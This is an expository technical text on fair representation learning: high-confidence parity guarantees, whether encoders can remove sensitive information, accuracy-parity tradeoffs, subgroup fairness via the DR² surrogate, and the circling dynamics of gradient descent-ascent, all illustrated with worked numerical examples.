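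Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, use a statistical test to address the problem of finite data. Users of their method, FRG, choose a threshold ε for the parity gap and a failure probability δ. FRG guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it will not return an encoder that allows any later classifier to exceed ε. It may return no encoder.

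FRG first sets part of the data aside. On the rest, it trains an encoder together with a discriminator, under the constraint that an estimated upper bound on the gap stays below ε. It then freezes the encoder and trains an *attacker*, a separate model that predicts S from Z. The theory behind this step is a theorem about any yes-or-no prediction Ŷ and two-valued S:

parity gap = |Cov(Ŷ, S)| / Var(S)

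If a share π of the people are women, the covariance equals π(1 − π) times the difference in approval rates, and π(1 − π) is the variance of S. The invented lender with 100 men and 100 women approved 34 women and 90 people in all, so the covariance is 0.17 − 0.45 × 0.50 = −0.055. Dividing its absolute value by the variance, 0.25, gives the lender's parity gap of 0.22. Var(S) depends only on the data, so the attacker with the largest absolute covariance also has the largest gap.

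The test uses the data that FRG set aside. It pairs men with women, takes the difference between the attacker's outputs in each pair, and computes a confidence interval for the average difference. If both ends of the interval lie within ε of zero, FRG returns the encoder. For example, with 800 pairs and an attacker that labels 53% of the men and 47% of the women as men, the measured gap is 0.06 and the interval at δ = 0.1 reaches about 0.10. This encoder would pass at ε = 0.12 and fail at ε = 0.08. After a failure, FRG does not try another candidate on the same data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

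Luo and colleagues state three assumptions. The people in the data must be independent draws from the population in which the encoder will be used. The sample must be large enough for Student's t-test, which treats the average difference as normally distributed. The attacker must be the best possible one. Luo and colleagues approximate this attacker with an ordinary network trained to predict S.

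That last assumption matters most, because the test accounts for limited data but not for a weak attacker. An attacker that answers "man" for everyone has a measured gap of zero with no variation, so it passes at any threshold. As in the example with 90% men, a network trained for accuracy can answer this way even when Z allows a gap of 40 points. Training the attacker for covariance or balanced accuracy would fit the theorem better.

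Luo and colleagues tested FRG and six rival methods on Adult, the health-insurance data and Californian census records, training each method on 20 random training sets, with δ set to 0.1. FRG stayed under the threshold in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most of the rivals, including Madras and colleagues' adversarial method, exceeded the threshold more often, especially when the later task was to predict S itself, even though their settings had met the threshold on validation data where possible. FARE, an earlier method with certificates, was also reliable, but the gaps it could certify were often several times the desired threshold. Twenty runs is a small number for checking a 10% failure rate, since even zero failures would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

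Strict guarantees can leave little useful information in the representation. On Adult, with ε = 0.035 and δ = 0.01, FRG returned an encoder only when it used a much more cautious estimate of the gap during training. Classifiers trained on the resulting representations reached an AUC of at most 0.59, and with slightly more caution the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance.

An upper bound on the mutual information would avoid the assumption about the attacker, but Luo and colleagues found such bounds too loose to leave a useful representation. Moving from a sample to the population also adds a large margin of error. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives a formula for how far the mutual information between decisions and S can differ between the sample and the population. For two groups, two possible decisions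 and 10,000 people, the formula allows an error of about 0.2 nats, even when its remaining term, κ, is zero. The mutual information here cannot exceed 0.69 nats, and 0.005 nats is enough for a 10-point gap between the groups.

### Encoders that hide information without removing it

A more basic objection is that many encoders may be unable to remove any information. If a deterministic encoder never gives two different inputs the same vector, then in principle one can recover X from Z, so Z contains all the information about S that X does. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, apply this argument to deep networks with one-to-one activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, and conclude that I(Z;S) equals I(X;S) at every layer, however long one trains.

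An encoder could, for instance, divide a revealing coordinate by a million. A discriminator with ordinary weights could then barely distinguish men from women, and its loss would rise to the level of guessing. But the division would not change the mutual information, and a vendor who rescales each column to a standard range, a routine step before training, would recover the coordinate intact.

However, a one-to-one activation function is not enough for the theorem, because each layer also multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs merges points. For example, x₁ + x₂ is 3 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). Cerrato and colleagues write that different inputs keep different vectors even when the representation has fewer dimensions than the data, but this is false in general for continuous inputs. If x₁ reveals a person's sex and x₂ is independent of both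 x₁ and sex, an encoder that outputs tanh(x₂) is deterministic, has a one-to-one activation function, and removes all information about sex. The encoder doesn't have to ignore x₁ completely, since in x₂ + 0.0001x₁ the ordinary variation in x₂ hides the tiny contribution from x₁.

The argument is stronger for finite lists of records, because almost any choice of weights keeps distinct records distinct. It also implies a difficulty for training. When the inputs are discrete, a deterministic encoder either merges two records or keeps them apart, so the mutual information changes in jumps and gradient descent has no slope to follow. A discriminator's loss changes smoothly as two records move closer together, but only because the discriminator is too limited to separate records that are very close.

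Cerrato and colleagues name several exceptions to their theorem. The ReLU activation function merges inputs because it sets every negative number to zero, and storing Z with only a few bits per number merges them too. The theorem also doesn't cover encoders that add random noise. As these exceptions suggest, attackers in their experiments recovered S more easily from deterministic encoders than from noisy or coarsely rounded ones, though an encoder with ReLU also leaked S.

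Adding noise to the representation gives the clearest guarantee. If one coordinate is 0 for every man and 0.1 for every woman, a vendor can separate the sexes perfectly. If the encoder adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the two distributions overlap almost completely, and no classifier can have a parity gap above 0.04. Rescaling does not help the vendor, because it magnifies the noise too. FRG's encoder, a variational autoencoder, is random in this way.

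Other methods use randomness to directly control how much information the representation Z contains about S. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) makes each neuron's output random and discrete, so one can compute the mutual information between a neuron and S without a discriminator. *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) uses randomisation to construct representations that keep as much information about the task as possible while I(Z;S) stays below a chosen limit.

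### What parity costs in accuracy

If the encoder succeeds completely and every later decision satisfies demographic parity, the classifier may have to lose some accuracy. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower bound on error that depends only on the *base rates*, the share of people in each group for whom Y = 1. Suppose these are 0.30 for men and 0.11 for women, close to the shares with high incomes in the Adult data. Under parity, the classifier predicts a high income for the same share r of both groups.

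Within a group, a predicted share can differ from the true share only through errors. The men's error rate is therefore at least |r − 0.30|, and the women's is at least |r − 0.11|. By the triangle inequality,

men's error rate + women's error rate ≥ |r − 0.30| + |r − 0.11| ≥ 0.30 − 0.11 = 0.19

So at least one group has an error rate of 9.5% or more, whatever the encoder and the classifier.

The two groups need not share these errors. If r is 0.30, the classifier could be right about every man and wrong about 19% of the women. Zhao and Gordon note that overall error can stay low while a minority group's error is high, because the overall rate weights each group by its size. Men make up about two-thirds of Adult, so training for overall accuracy favours putting all the errors on the women, which gives an overall error of about 6%, over putting them all on the men, which gives 13%.

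If parity is only approximate, the bound falls by the parity gap. For a representation whose best discriminator has a balanced accuracy of 0.55, the two error rates must still sum to at least 0.19 − 0.10 = 0.09. If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero and parity need not reduce accuracy.

The bound does not apply to equalized odds or *accuracy parity*, both of which a perfect classifier always satisfies. Accuracy parity requires equal error rates across groups, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses it as an alternative. The theorem counts errors against the recorded label, so if past discrimination has distorted that label, some of the "errors" may be corrections.

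Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on Adult with a discriminator at four fairness strengths. The exact base rates in their data were 0.310 and 0.113, so the bound in the last column is 0.197 minus the parity gap:

| Fairness strength λ | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Parity gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
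| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

The errors rise as the gap shrinks, as the theory suggests, but the bound accounts for little of the lost accuracy. Income is hard to predict from census records, so even the unconstrained network's errors sum to 0.275, well above the minimum that exact parity would require. Raising λ to 5 removed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising it to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points but hardly reduced the gap further. That additional loss came from the training method, since the bound barely changed.

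Zhao and Gordon's paper also shows that fair representations limit the difference between the groups' error rates, provided that Y is not too noisy and the best decision rule is similar for both groups. On Adult, this effect was small. The difference was 0.115 without a discriminator, 0.106 at λ = 5 and 0.112 at λ = 50.

Asking for parity and equalized odds together is much more expensive. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, a representation that satisfies both exactly contains no information about Y. Their approximate version, for a yes-or-no decision, says that in each group

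|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ (parity gap + equalized-odds gap) / (difference in base rates)

where the equalized-odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. With the base rates of 0.30 and 0.11, a parity gap of 0.02 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.05 / 0.19 = 0.26. A classifier that finds 80% of the high earners would then also have to mislabel at least 54% of the others.

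Matsui Smola and Smola compared this limit with adversarial, variational and prototype-based encoders on Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data. Most of the encoders kept far less information about Y than the limit allows for their level of unfairness. Decision rules with a separate randomised threshold for each group did reach the limit over part of the range, but applying them requires knowing each person's group. For the group whose outcomes were harder to predict, the best rule with exact equalized odds was as informative as the best threshold rule without a fairness constraint in all 30 combinations of dataset and random split. All the information loss was in the group whose outcomes were easier to predict.

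## How weights over many subgroups enter the game, and why they are kept on a sphere

The guarantees so far compare two groups, such as men and women. But people belong to several groups at once, and q yes-or-no attributes divide them into 2^q *subgroups*. Sex and age (over 40 or not) give 4 subgroups, while eighteen attributes give 262,144. Fairness on each attribute alone does not ensure fairness on their combinations. The rule in the earlier example treats both sexes and both races equally overall, but approves every Black woman and rejects every Black man.

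Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem *fairness gerrymandering*, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. It can arise unintentionally, as in their experiments on real data, where standard training methods produced classifiers with similar violations.

Demanding fairness for every possible set of people would not work, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of groups in advance, such as all groups that a combination of sensitive attributes can define. For demographic parity, they require of each group that

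(group's share of the population) × |group's approval rate − overall approval rate| ≤ limit

With a limit of 0.005, the approval rate of a group that makes up half the population can differ from the overall rate by up to 1 percentage point, and the rate of a group that makes up 1% can differ by up to 50 points. That is generous to small groups, but they need some allowance because nobody can accurately estimate an approval rate from a few people.

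With thousands of groups, even checking a finished classifier is difficult. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group for which the classifier violates the fairness constraint is essentially as hard as predicting the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes. A discriminator does the reverse, predicting the attributes from the decisions. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast method solves the problem in every case, even for simple combinations of attributes. In practice, though, ordinary learning algorithms often do well on such problems, so one can use them to audit classifiers.

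### Weights that add up to 1

For training, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between a Learner, who chooses a classifier or a random mixture of classifiers, and an Auditor, who puts weights on groups. The Learner minimises and the Auditor maximises

classification error + Σ λ_g × (violation for group g − limit)

Each group has two weights, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low, so no weight needs to be negative. The weights sum to at most a constant C.

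Because this objective is linear in the weights, the Auditor never needs to split weight between groups. Suppose three groups exceed the limit by 0.02, 0.05 and −0.01, and C is 10. Putting all the weight on the second group adds 0.5 to the Learner's loss, and any other division adds less. If no group exceeds the limit, the Auditor does best by setting every weight to zero. Kearns and colleagues also prove that at a near-exact solution of the game, no group exceeds the limit by much more than 1/C.

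Group-robust training uses weights in a similar way, but applies them to each group's prediction error. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) let the maximising player choose a point on the *simplex*, the set of vectors of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture of groups is the worst single group.

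The limits on the weights are essential. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* that without them, the maximising player could always raise the loss by scaling up the weights. A negative weight on a group would also reward the model for errors on that group. Their method is meant for data without group labels. A second network takes each person's X and Y and assigns a weight of 1 plus a non-negative amount that averages 1, so everyone still counts.

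Because the maximum puts all the weight on one group, the weights can jump from group to group as the model improves. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao and Li (2026) keep the simplex but allow a penalty for moving away from equal weights, so the best weights can be spread over several groups.

Minimising the worst group's error is a different goal from making predictions independent of S. Lahoti and colleagues state that their criterion permits inequalities between groups. *On the Fairness ROAD* adds robust optimisation to adversarial debiasing to make predictions fair within regions of the data that nobody specified in advance.

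### One discriminator for many subsets

*Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds weights over named groups to the adversarial game. Its method, DRAF, trains a predictor f together with a discriminator g. The predictor takes the sensitive attributes as inputs. The discriminator receives only the predictor's output f_i for each person i, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, though the formulas would also work with the representation Z_i in place of f_i.

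DRAF compares each of M *subgroup-subsets* with everyone outside it. A subgroup-subset is a union of subgroups, such as all women, and the user chooses the M subsets. Kim and colleagues recommend including every group defined by one or two attributes, and every full subgroup that contains at least a share γ of the people.

The list of groups needs to include the broad ones even when it already includes the small ones. The preprint of Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives an example with four subgroups of 10 people each. The model approves 90% of the people in two subgroups, which make up half the population, and 10% in the other two. The size-weighted violation is only 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 for each subgroup, although the approval rates of the two halves differ by 80 percentage points. Kearns and colleagues' framework would also need the halves added to its class of groups, where each half has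 a violation of 0.2.

Giving each subset its own discriminator soon takes a lot of computation. With 18 attributes, there are 36 groups defined by one attribute and 612 defined by two, which would require 648 discriminators before counting any full subgroups. DRAF instead uses one discriminator and a *subgroup weight vector* v, with one number for each subset.

Each person has a membership vector c_i, whose entries are +1 for subsets the person belongs to and −1 for the others. If the subsets are "women", "people over 40" and "married women over 40", an unmarried woman of 50 has c_i = (1, 1, −1). A weight vector v assigns each person the score v·c_i. With v = (0, 1, 0), the score is +1 for people over 40 and −1 for everyone else. A v with several nonzero entries combines several memberships.

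Writing g_i for g(f_i) and μ for the average score, Kim and colleagues define

DR² = 1 − [Σ(v·c_i − g_i)² − Σ(g_i − μ)²] / Σ(v·c_i − μ)²

Training adjusts the discriminator and v to make the absolute value of DR² large, and the predictor to make it small. The name "doubly regressing" means that both sides of the regression, g_i and v·c_i, can change. The vector v must lie on the *unit sphere*, so its squared entries add up to 1, but its entries can be negative.

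### What the formula measures

The definition resembles the R² of a regression, but it reduces to a simpler expression that the paper does not write out for a general v. Let a_i stand for the score v·c_i. Since a_i − g_i = (a_i − μ) − (g_i − μ), expanding the first square gives

Σ(a_i − g_i)² = Σ(a_i − μ)² − 2Σ(a_i − μ)(g_i − μ) + Σ(g_i − μ)²

The definition subtracts the last term, so it cancels. Dividing the rest by Σ(a_i − μ)² gives 1 minus a ratio, and the 1 cancels against the 1 at the start of the definition:

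DR² = 2Σ(a_i − μ)(g_i − μ) / Σ(a_i − μ)² = 2 Cov(v·c, g) / Var(v·c)

Here μ is the average of the scores, not of g, but this doesn't change the covariance because the deviations a_i − μ add up to zero.

DR² is therefore twice the slope of the line that best predicts g from the score. When v is a coordinate vector, with a 1 for one subset and 0 elsewhere, members of that subset score +1 and non-members score −1. These scores are two units apart, so twice the slope is the difference in average g between members and non-members. The largest such difference over all allowed discriminators is the integral probability metric (IPM) for that subset.

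Kim and colleagues state this last result as a theorem. The theorem is correct, but one line of a lemma in their appendix omits the factor of 2 and equates the difference in averages with Cov/Var. For two women with g = 1 and two men with g = 0, the difference is 1, the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, so Cov/Var is half the difference. The last step of the lemma's proof includes the missing ½. The theorem's proof uses the faulty line, but a second error there cancels the first.

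The vector v needs a fixed length because rescaling it changes DR². Halving every entry of v halves the covariance but divides the variance by four, so DR² doubles. Without a constraint, the maximising player could raise the value indefinitely by shrinking v towards zero. Lahoti and colleagues' weights have the opposite problem, since the value rises as the weights grow.

All the coordinate vectors lie on the unit sphere, so the maximum over the sphere is at least as large as the worst gap for any single subset:

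largest IPM over the M subsets ≤ largest |DR²| over all g and all v on the sphere

Kim and colleagues use this inequality to justify DRAF, since a predictor that makes the right-hand side small must also make every listed gap small. The guarantee requires the true maximum, but training finds only one g and one v, and the value of DR² they give can be lower than the worst gap.

### An example with two attributes

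Suppose the subsets are "women" and "people over 40", the four combinations of sex and age are equally common, and g is fixed. On average g is 0.3 higher for women than for men, and 0.4 higher for people over 40 than for everyone else. The group averages could be these:

| | Average g | Score v·c for v = (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Women over 40 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Other women | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| Men over 40 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
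| Other men | 0.15 | −1.4 |

Because the attributes are balanced and independent, Var(v·c) is v₁² + v₂², and the formula becomes

DR² = (0.3v₁ + 0.4v₂) / (v₁² + v₂²)

On the unit sphere the denominator is 1, so the numerator is largest when v points along (0.3, 0.4). This gives v = (0.6, 0.8) and a value of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The true worst gap on the list is 0.4. The surrogate exceeds it because v combines the two differences, which add up for women over 40.

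Other choices of v show why the simplex would be a poor replacement for the sphere in this formula:

| v | Length | DR² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the weights were on the simplex, the maximising player could inflate the value by spreading weight over several subsets, simply because that shortens v. For example, (0.5, 0.5) is shorter than either coordinate vector. On the sphere, v has a fixed length, which prevents this, but the value can still overestimate the gap. With M balanced, independent subsets that all have the same gap for one g, the value on the sphere is √M times that gap, or about 4.2 times for 18 attributes.

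Protection against gerrymandering comes from the list of subsets, because the search over v on the sphere covers only that list. Suppose g is 1 for women over 40 and for men 40 and under, and 0 for everyone else. The gaps by sex and by age are then both zero, and so is the covariance of g with every combination of the two memberships, so DR² is zero for every v. Adding "women over 40" to the list reveals the problem, because g averages 1 for them and ⅓ for everyone else.

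### When the variance disappears

The denominator causes trouble if the list includes both a subset and its complement, as Kim and colleagues' recommended list does. If someone's entry for "women" is +1, the entry for "men" is −1, and the other way round. With weight α on women and β on men, everyone's score is α − β times their entry for "women", so

DR² = (difference in average g) / (α − β)

At v = (0.8, 0.6), which is on the sphere, a gap of 0.1 becomes 0.5. As α and β approach each other, the value grows without limit, and when they are equal both the covariance and the variance are zero. The inequality still holds, but an infinite upper bound gives no information about how fair the predictor is.

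The variance can still be zero after the complements are removed. Everyone belongs to exactly one of the four combinations of sex and age, so if the list includes all four, equal weights give everyone the same score. More generally, if there are K occupied subgroups and the list has more than K − 1 subsets, some v gives a score with zero variance. In the Adult census data, Kim and colleagues use sex, race, age and marital status, which make 16 subgroups, so the limit is 15 subsets. Their rule produces 46: 8 single-attribute groups, 24 two-attribute groups and 14 sufficiently large subgroups.

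Neither the definition of DR² nor the printed algorithm puts a lower limit on the variance or removes redundant subsets. Kim and colleagues do pass the value through a transformation "for numerical stability",

F = log[(1 + |DR²|/2) / (1 − |DR²|/2)]

F is close to |DR²| when |DR²| is small. But F goes to infinity as |DR²| approaches 2 and is undefined above 2, so it does not solve the problem. The paper reports that v ended up close to a coordinate vector in its runs. This is surprising given the printed formula, because when "women" and "men" are both on the list, moving a little weight from "women" to "men" always raises the value.

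Nearly redundant subsets can also inflate the surrogate. Suppose two balanced attributes agree for 95% of people, and the gaps are again 0.3 and 0.4. With weights of 0.71 and −0.71, the attributes nearly cancel, leaving a variance of only 0.1, and DR² has an absolute value of 0.71. Such close overlaps are likely, since one of Kim and colleagues' datasets includes several measures of recent immigration that differ mainly in the number of years they cover.

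A very small subset has a similar effect. If a subset contains 1% of the people, its membership entries have a variance of only 0.04, so most of v's length can be on that subset without adding much to the denominator. If this subset has a gap of 0.4 and an independent, balanced one has a gap of 0.3, then v = (0.987, 0.16) gives DR² ≈ 0.99, more than twice the worst gap.

Fixing the variance of the scores instead of the length of v would keep the value finite, but the gap of a subset with 1% of the people would then count for only a fifth of its size. Adding a small constant to the denominator would also keep the value finite, but the inequality would no longer hold exactly.

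### The training algorithm

Kim and colleagues train the predictor to minimise the task loss plus λ × F. In the notation used earlier for the basic game, their Algorithm 1 is:

```
choose λ, step sizes a, b and e, and subsets W_1 ... W_M
compute c_i for every person             # fixed during training
set starting values for f, g and v

repeat until convergence or T rounds:
    f_i    = predictor(x_i, s_i) for every person
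    L_task = average cross_entropy(f_i, y_i)
    F      = transformed DR², from f_i, g and v

    w_g = w_g + b · gradient of F        # ascent on discriminator
    v   = v   + e · gradient of F        # ascent on subset weights
    v   = v / length of v                # back to the unit sphere

    w_f = w_f − a · (gradient of L_task + λ · gradient of F)
```

F rises when v shrinks, so the gradient always has a component that points towards the centre of the sphere. Rescaling v in every round, by dividing it by its length, removes that part of the step and keeps the change in direction. The direction of v determines how the weight is divided among the subsets.

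If a person is missing data on some attribute, the affected entries of c_i can be set to 0, and the person still counts in comparisons that depend only on known attributes.

The sphere is not convex, which is a theoretical disadvantage. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the sphere, and the average of v and −v is zero, where DR² is undefined. In Kearns and colleagues' game, any average of the Auditor's weight vectors is another allowed choice. They use this convexity to prove that it makes no difference which player commits first, and that the players' average choices approach a solution. Neither proof carries over to DRAF. Using the solid ball instead would restore convexity, but it would also allow v to shrink to zero. The predictor's side of the game isn't convex either, because DRAF's predictor is a neural network.

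Kim and colleagues also describe a version for equalized odds, but its printed formula makes the wrong comparison. For true positive rates, it sets an entry of c_i to +1 if the person belongs to the subset and has Y = 1, and to −1 for everyone else. This compares women who would repay with all other applicants, including people who would default, instead of with men who would repay. The earlier lender with perfect foresight satisfies equalized odds, but approves all 40 women who would repay and only 60 of the other 160 applicants, so the formula gives a gap of 0.625 and penalises a perfect predictor. Computing DR² separately among people with Y = 1 and people with Y = 0 would give the intended comparison.

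### How small a subset can be

A predictor that treats a subset fairly in the training data may still treat it unfairly in the wider population. Kim and colleagues bound this error in their Theorem 3.1. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, every predictor in the chosen class satisfies

true worst gap − measured worst gap ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 log(2n|W|) / n_W)

Here n is the number of people in the sample, |W| is the number of subsets on the list, and n_W is the number of people in the smallest subset or complement. B is the largest absolute value g can take. R measures how easily the predictor and discriminator can fit random noise. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_W for the linear models and neural networks that Kim and colleagues consider. Apart from a log n term, the error is therefore of order √(log|W| / n_W).

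The number of subsets matters much less than the size of the smallest one. Suppose the sample has 30,000 people and the list has 46 subsets, the smallest with 300 members. If g ranges from −½ to ½, the second term is 0.31. With a thousand times as many subsets, it rises only to 0.38. If the smallest of the 46 subsets instead has 3 members, the term rises to 3.1, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. Reducing the term to even 0.1 would require about 3,000 people in the smallest subset. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing subsets than for certifying a trained model.

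Sagawa and colleagues observed the same effect in group-robust training on 4,795 bird photographs. With strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test images in the smallest group, which had 56 training images, and by 1.0 point in the largest. They propose adding an amount proportional to 1/√(group size) to each group's loss, so that training gives more weight to groups likely to do worse on new data. Without strong regularisation, their networks fitted every group's training images almost perfectly, so there were almost no training errors left to reweight.

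The share γ is DRAF's main control over this problem. A high value excludes combinations that might need protection, while a low one admits groups too small to assess. Kim and colleagues choose γ by comparing results on validation data, and the choice can end up very low. One of their datasets has 1,994 US communities and 18 attributes, and only 1,180 of the 262,144 possible subgroups contain any communities. For this dataset, they set γ to 0.01 in the preprint, which requires about 20 communities per subgroup, and to 0.001 in the published version, which admits subgroups of two. They advise a moderate value and acknowledge that a low γ does not guarantee fairness for small subgroups.

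## Why gradient descent-ascent can circle, stall or diverge

With small enough steps, every update of ordinary gradient descent lowers the loss, so the loss measures progress. *Gradient descent-ascent*, in which one player steps down the gradient of a shared objective while the other steps up it, has no such measure. The encoder and discriminator are trained in opposition, and the objective can rise and fall forever, even when each player has a single weight.

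### The smallest fairness game

Suppose half of the people are women (s = 1), half are men (s = −1), and the only input is the attribute itself, so x = s. The encoder multiplies x by a weight θ and outputs z = θx. The discriminator gives "woman" the probability σ(φz), where φ is its only weight. A woman's cross-entropy is then log(1 + exp(−φθ)), and a man's is the same, because his z and his label both have the opposite sign. The shared loss is

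L = log(1 + exp(−φθ))

There is no task yet, so training adjusts the encoder only to raise L and the discriminator to lower it. The encoder is fair at θ = 0, where everyone gets z = 0. At any other θ, an attacker can tell each person's sex from the sign of z.

Let p = σ(−φθ), the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong sex. Differentiating L shows that the encoder changes θ at the rate −φp and the discriminator changes φ at the rate θp. With infinitely small steps,

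rate of change of (θ² + φ²) = 2θ × (−φp) + 2φ × (θp) = 0

The pair therefore stays at the same distance from (0, 0) and circles it. From θ = 1, φ = 0, the first half of the circle looks like this:

| θ | φ | L | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 | Z reveals everyone's sex, but the discriminator only guesses |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.47 | The discriminator has learned to tell the groups apart |
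| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | The encoder is fair for an instant |
| −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.97 | The discriminator takes women for men and men for women |
| −1 | 0 | 0.69 | Z reveals everyone's sex again, with the signs swapped |

When θ reaches zero, φ is at its largest, so the encoder's gradient carries θ past the fair point. The loss is 0.69, the value for random guessing, both where the encoder is fair and where it leaks most. Stopping training as soon as the discriminator does no better than chance could therefore leave the encoder at the point where it leaks most.

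Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, analysed the same equations in a different setting they call the Dirac-GAN. Their generator puts all its samples at a point θ, all the real data are at 0, and the discriminator is a straight line with slope φ. They explain that training circles because nothing pushes the discriminator's slope towards zero near the solution. Earlier work had proved that training settles down near a solution when the real and generated data have smooth densities. The problem arises when the data lie on a thin subset of the space, as Mescheder and colleagues expect images to do. A deterministic encoder applied to a finite table of census records also produces such data, because its outputs are isolated points.

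### What finite steps and penalties change

Real training takes steps of some size η. If both players move at once, the new weights are θ − ηφp and φ + ηθp. Squaring and adding them gives

new θ² + φ² = (1 + η²p²) × (old θ² + φ²)

The factor is always above 1, so the pair spirals outwards. From θ = 1, φ = 0 with η = 0.5, the first step gives θ = 1, φ = 0.25, and θ² + φ² grows from 1 to 1.0625. At this step size, the distance roughly doubles with every lap close to the fair point. At η = 0.05 it grows by about 8% per lap, so smaller steps slow the divergence but don't stop it.

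Alternating steps do better. If the discriminator moves first and the encoder responds to its new weight, then θ² + φ² + (η/2)θφ stays constant near the fair point. The pair therefore follows a slightly tilted ellipse around that point without converging or diverging. Mescheder and colleagues also found stable cycles of this kind in their experiments. Their analysis implies that with k discriminator steps for each encoder step, the cycle becomes unstable once the step size η exceeds 4/√k, so extra discriminator steps lower the limit.

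Weight decay works better. It adds (γ/2)φ² to the discriminator's loss, which supplies the missing push by pulling φ towards zero. With γ = 0.1 and infinitely small steps, the distance to the fair point roughly halves with every lap. Simultaneous steps converge near the fair point only if the step size η is below 0.4, but alternating steps also converge at 0.5.

In a larger network, the corresponding penalty applies to the gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to its input. Mescheder and colleagues prove that this penalty makes training converge for general generative networks, but only when training starts near a solution and the steps are small enough.

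Noise has a similar effect. If the encoder adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to z, a steep discriminator makes confident mistakes about people whom the noise pushes to the wrong side. The discriminator therefore does better with a smaller φ, and the distance to the fair point falls by about 80% per lap.

Replacing cross-entropy with an integral probability metric (IPM) does not stop the circling. Suppose the discriminator is linear with a slope between −1 and 1. Its best slope is 1 when θ is positive and −1 when θ is negative, so it jumps whenever θ crosses zero. Mescheder and colleagues prove that, in their example, such training generally does not converge with a fixed step size and a fixed number of discriminator steps per round.

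The pair can also stall away from a solution. At θ = φ = 3, the discriminator predicts everyone's sex correctly and with near certainty, so p is only 0.0001. A step with η = 0.5 then changes θ by only 0.0002. The loss curve is flat, as it would be at a solution, even though the representation still reveals everyone's sex.

Changing the encoder's loss addresses this. In their original paper, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that the generator lower −log p instead of raising −log(1 − p), which gives it a strong gradient exactly when the discriminator is confident and right. In the small game, this change also turns the circle into a very slow inward spiral. Getting from a distance of 0.1 to 0.01 takes about a hundred times as long as getting from 1 to 0.1.

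Roy and Boddeti's entropy target removes the circling. It trains the encoder to push the discriminator's output towards 0.5 instead of towards the wrong label. The encoder's gradient is zero whenever that output is 0.5, so θ shrinks towards zero without crossing it. Starting from θ = 1 and φ = 0, the parameters settle at θ = 0 with φ between 1.4 and 1.8.

### What a task adds

An encoder also has a task. Suppose z should reproduce x, with half the squared error as the task loss. Because x² = 1, this loss is ½(θ − 1)², and the full objective is

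E = ½(θ − 1)² − λL

The task pulls θ towards 1 and the fairness term pushes it towards 0. The gradients with respect to θ and φ both vanish only at θ = 0, φ = 2/λ. The discriminator's slope is nonzero there, which lets the fairness term's gradient on the encoder cancel the task's gradient.

The outcome depends on the fairness strength λ. At λ = 2, with infinitely small steps starting from θ = 1, φ = 0, the parameters overshoot once and then spiral into the fair point. The task loss curves upwards in θ, which damps the rotation much as weight decay on φ does.

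At λ = 0.5 the task term outweighs the fairness term. For any φ, the fairness term can push a positive θ down with a force of at most about 0.28λ/θ, while the task term pushes it up with a force of 1 − θ. The two balance at θ = 0.83, so an encoder that starts at 1 never gets below that value. As φ keeps growing, the discriminator's predictions move closer to 0 or 1 and the fairness term's force fades. Over a long run, θ returns towards 1, about where it would have been without a discriminator.

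### Games without a saddle point

The classical minimax theorem guarantees a saddle point if the objective is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, and both choose from bounded, closed, convex sets. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph is never below the graph, and concave if the line is never above it. When the players are neural networks with hidden layers, the objective generally satisfies neither condition, because the networks' weights multiply one another and pass through nonlinear functions.

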